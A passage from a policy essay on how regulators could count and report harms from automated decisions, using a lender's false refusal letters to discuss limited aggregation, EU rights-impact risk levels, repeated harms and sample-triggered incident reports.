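Some philosophers think that harms to different people can be added together only in some cases. T. M. Scanlon defended a view of this kind in 1998, and Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, explains it with a health manager who can either save one young adult's life or spare many other people a lesser harm. On this view, preventing enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over saving the life, but no number of mild, day-long headaches should.

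The rule works in three steps:

1. Each person has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
3. The manager should satisfy the largest total of relevant claims, giving more weight to stronger ones.

We can test whether a claim is relevant by asking whether the person with the weaker claim, being as self-interested as morality allows, could put it ahead of the stronger one. A person may use his own resources to prevent his own paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but he may not do so to prevent a headache.

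In an online survey that Voorhoeve cites, 63.9% of 532 people gave this pair of answers. Another 4.1% thought that enough cases of either condition could outweigh the life, and 31.2% thought that neither could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

The rule can give inconsistent results. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart describes Joe Horton's objection that all such views have one of two odd results. In one, the losing side can overtake the winning side when both gain extra claims, even though the losing side gains fewer and weaker ones. In the other, two groups that each lose separately can win when the two choices are combined. Hart denies that this is fatal, but a regulator would still be in an awkward position if deciding two cases together reversed the priorities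 it had reached by deciding them separately.

Voorhoeve's rule matters for the letters only when they compete with something else. Suppose a regulator has one team of inspectors and must send it either to the lender or to the maker of a medical device that will kill a patient if nobody intervenes. Wasted afternoons shouldn't outweigh the patient's life, whether there are ten thousand of them or ten million. But if the alternative is a chatbot that gives incomplete answers, the claims on both sides are small, and the numbers matter in full. The rule therefore permits counting letters, but not a single harm score in which enough letters cancel out a death.

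The rule doesn't settle how to treat the 200 lost loans. The lender's critics could describe them as a 2% chance of losing a loan for each of 10,000 people, which makes each person's claim look weak, or as a certain loss for 200 people, which makes each claim look much stronger. Voorhoeve's 2015 paper covers only decisions under certainty about naturally occurring harms, but the lender's decision involved uncertainty and the harm did not occur naturally. Publishing both the 2% risk and the 200 losses at least lets readers choose between the two descriptions.

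### Four levels for each right

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) avoids using a single score. This May 2026 note from a research ethics team at the European Commission helps researchers who apply for EU funding assess how their AI projects could affect people's rights. It "does not constitute official EU guidance".

*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a note that has researchers rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on the probability of harm, its severity, the number of people at risk and the difficulty of remedying it. Researchers don't convert the ratings into numbers or average them across rights. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already set out the same four levels and rejected a cumulative score in which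 a low risk to one right could offset a high risk to another.

In counting procedural harms, it seems right not to let a good score on one step offset a failure on another. In the US reviews of unemployment decisions, for example, points for a thorough interview don't help a claimant whose letter left out how to appeal.

The advice doesn't rule out adding up the people affected by one failure, but Mantelero's 2024 article recommends considering their share of the affected group instead of the absolute number. Shares keep harm to small groups from being overlooked. If a lender sent false reasons to 90 of its 100 Somali-speaking applicants, the number would look trivial next to a failure affecting 10,000 people, but the share would not. Shares alone hide the scale of a failure, because a lender that misinformed 10 of 40 people would look as bad as one that misinformed 10,000 of 40,000. Publishing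 both the number and the share takes almost no extra work.

Four levels are also too coarse to track progress. The lender could cut its false letters from 25% to 15% of refusals and stay at the same level. Ratings like these work better for planning a system than for checking how it performed.

The official EU assessment is also mainly a planning exercise. In November 2026 the European Commission published a draft template for organizations that must assess how certain high-risk AI systems will affect people's rights before using them. Its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until January 15, 2027, and says the duty applies from December 2, 2027. Organizations must update the information if it changes while they use the system, so a measured failure rate would be an obvious addition.

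### When the same people are harmed again

A total also doesn't show how many people were harmed or how often. Suppose five lenders buy the same letter-writing software and each sends 2,000 false letters. The total is 10,000 whether the letters go to 10,000 people once each or to the same 2,000 people five times each. The rate and the expected 200 lost reversals are also the same in both cases.

For the people concerned, the two cases are very different. Someone with one false letter has a 2% chance of losing a reversal. Someone with five has a chance of

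1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

of losing at least one, if the five appeals would have been independent. She is also less likely to discover the mistake. An applicant who gets a false reason from one lender may learn the real problem from the next, but five matching letters will probably convince her that the false reason is true.

As in Parfit's example of the torturers, each lender adds a little to a harm that becomes serious only when one person receives all of it. Hiring models that keep rejecting the same applicants raise a similar concern. A better record would show how many people had one failure, how many had two, and so on.

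No single lender can produce that record, since each sees only its own letters. The software supplier or a regulator might be able to link the files, but that would put a lot of sensitive financial data in one place, so it may be wiser to link only an occasional sample.

Averages can hide differences between groups in the same way. Suppose the first lender wrote to 30,000 people in English and 10,000 in Spanish. If 3,000 of the English letters and 7,000 of the Spanish ones were false, the overall rate is still 25%, but the rate is 10% for English letters and 70% for Spanish ones.

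### What a usable report would contain

The form below combines ideas from several sources and is not an existing legal requirement. Its separate entries for process and result come from US food-benefit reviews, its exposure figure from Mengesha and colleagues, and its rule against averaging different harms from Mantelero. The example assumes the lender checked a random sample of 800 refusals and found 200 false reasons.

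| Entry | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Process step that failed | The reason in the refusal letter differed from the one the system used |
| Standard that applied | Credit rules that require accurate reasons |
| People exposed | 40,000 refused applicants in one year |
| People affected | About 10,000, or 25% |
| Uncertainty | 22% to 28%, or about 8,800 to 11,200 people |
| Differences between groups | 10% of English letters and 70% of Spanish ones |
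| Repeated failures | Unknown, because the lender can't see other lenders' letters |
| How the lender detected it | By comparing letters with system records in a random sample |
| Effect on results | About 200 lost reversals, or 40 to 460 if between 1% and 11.5% would have appealed |
| Who could still appeal | About 1,600 people under the normal 60-day deadline, or everyone if the lender reopens appeals |

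About 1,600 recipients can still appeal if the lender sent the false letters evenly through the year, because about a sixth of them would still be within the 60-day window. This entry is easy to leave out, but it is the most urgent because the number falls every day.

The entry on detection helps readers judge the other entries. A rate from a random sample can be used as an estimate for all refusals. If the lender had instead found the fault through 50 complaints, it should report 50 confirmed cases and leave the rate blank until it has drawn a sample. Several entries can legitimately be "unknown", which is more informative than a zero.

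The form would need changes for other failures. In a steering case, people may have no right to appeal, so the last entry could record who can still cancel a purchase. For a chatbot, the operator may know how many conversations were affected but not how many people had them.

### Reporting a rate without a known victim

Most incident rules apply only after someone identifies an event. A regulator could instead require a report whenever a routine sample suggests that the failure rate is above a set limit. Nobody would need to complain or show that any refusal was wrong. CAPER, the error rate for refused or ended food benefits, is already measured this way, though it doesn't trigger incident reports.

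Suppose the limit on false reasons is 5% and each lender checks 400 random refusals a year. A lender at the limit would expect to find 20 false reasons, but could easily find 24 by chance. If lenders must file a report when they find 28 or more, that lender has about a 5% chance of having to file. A lender with a true rate of 8% has about an 80% chance, and the invented lender, which would expect 100, is almost certain to file.

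A percentage limit alone would be too lenient on the largest operators. A lender with a 2% failure rate and a million refusals would almost never reach the trigger, even though it misinforms 20,000 people, twice as many as the invented lender. The rule could also require a report when the estimated number of people affected passes a fixed figure, such as 1,000.

Setting the percentage is hard. The lowest state CAPER in fiscal 2024 was South Dakota's 7.07%, so a 5% limit on that measure would probably have required a report from every state. Regulators would learn little from those reports, and operators would treat them as routine paperwork. A separate limit for each type of fault would work better, with a low one for missing appeal instructions and a higher one for letters that arrive a few days late.

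Operators would also have reasons to cheat, so an outside auditor should draw the sample, and missing records should count as failures, as they do in the food-benefit reviews.

Once the trigger is reached, the lender would search its records for everyone the defect affected, send each of them the true reason, and reopen appeals. If the assumptions in the example are right, about 500 people would appeal and about 200 would win. The real numbers would probably be lower, because some people will have borrowed elsewhere or given up. But the lender would know who the successful applicants were, where before it could only estimate how many there would be.
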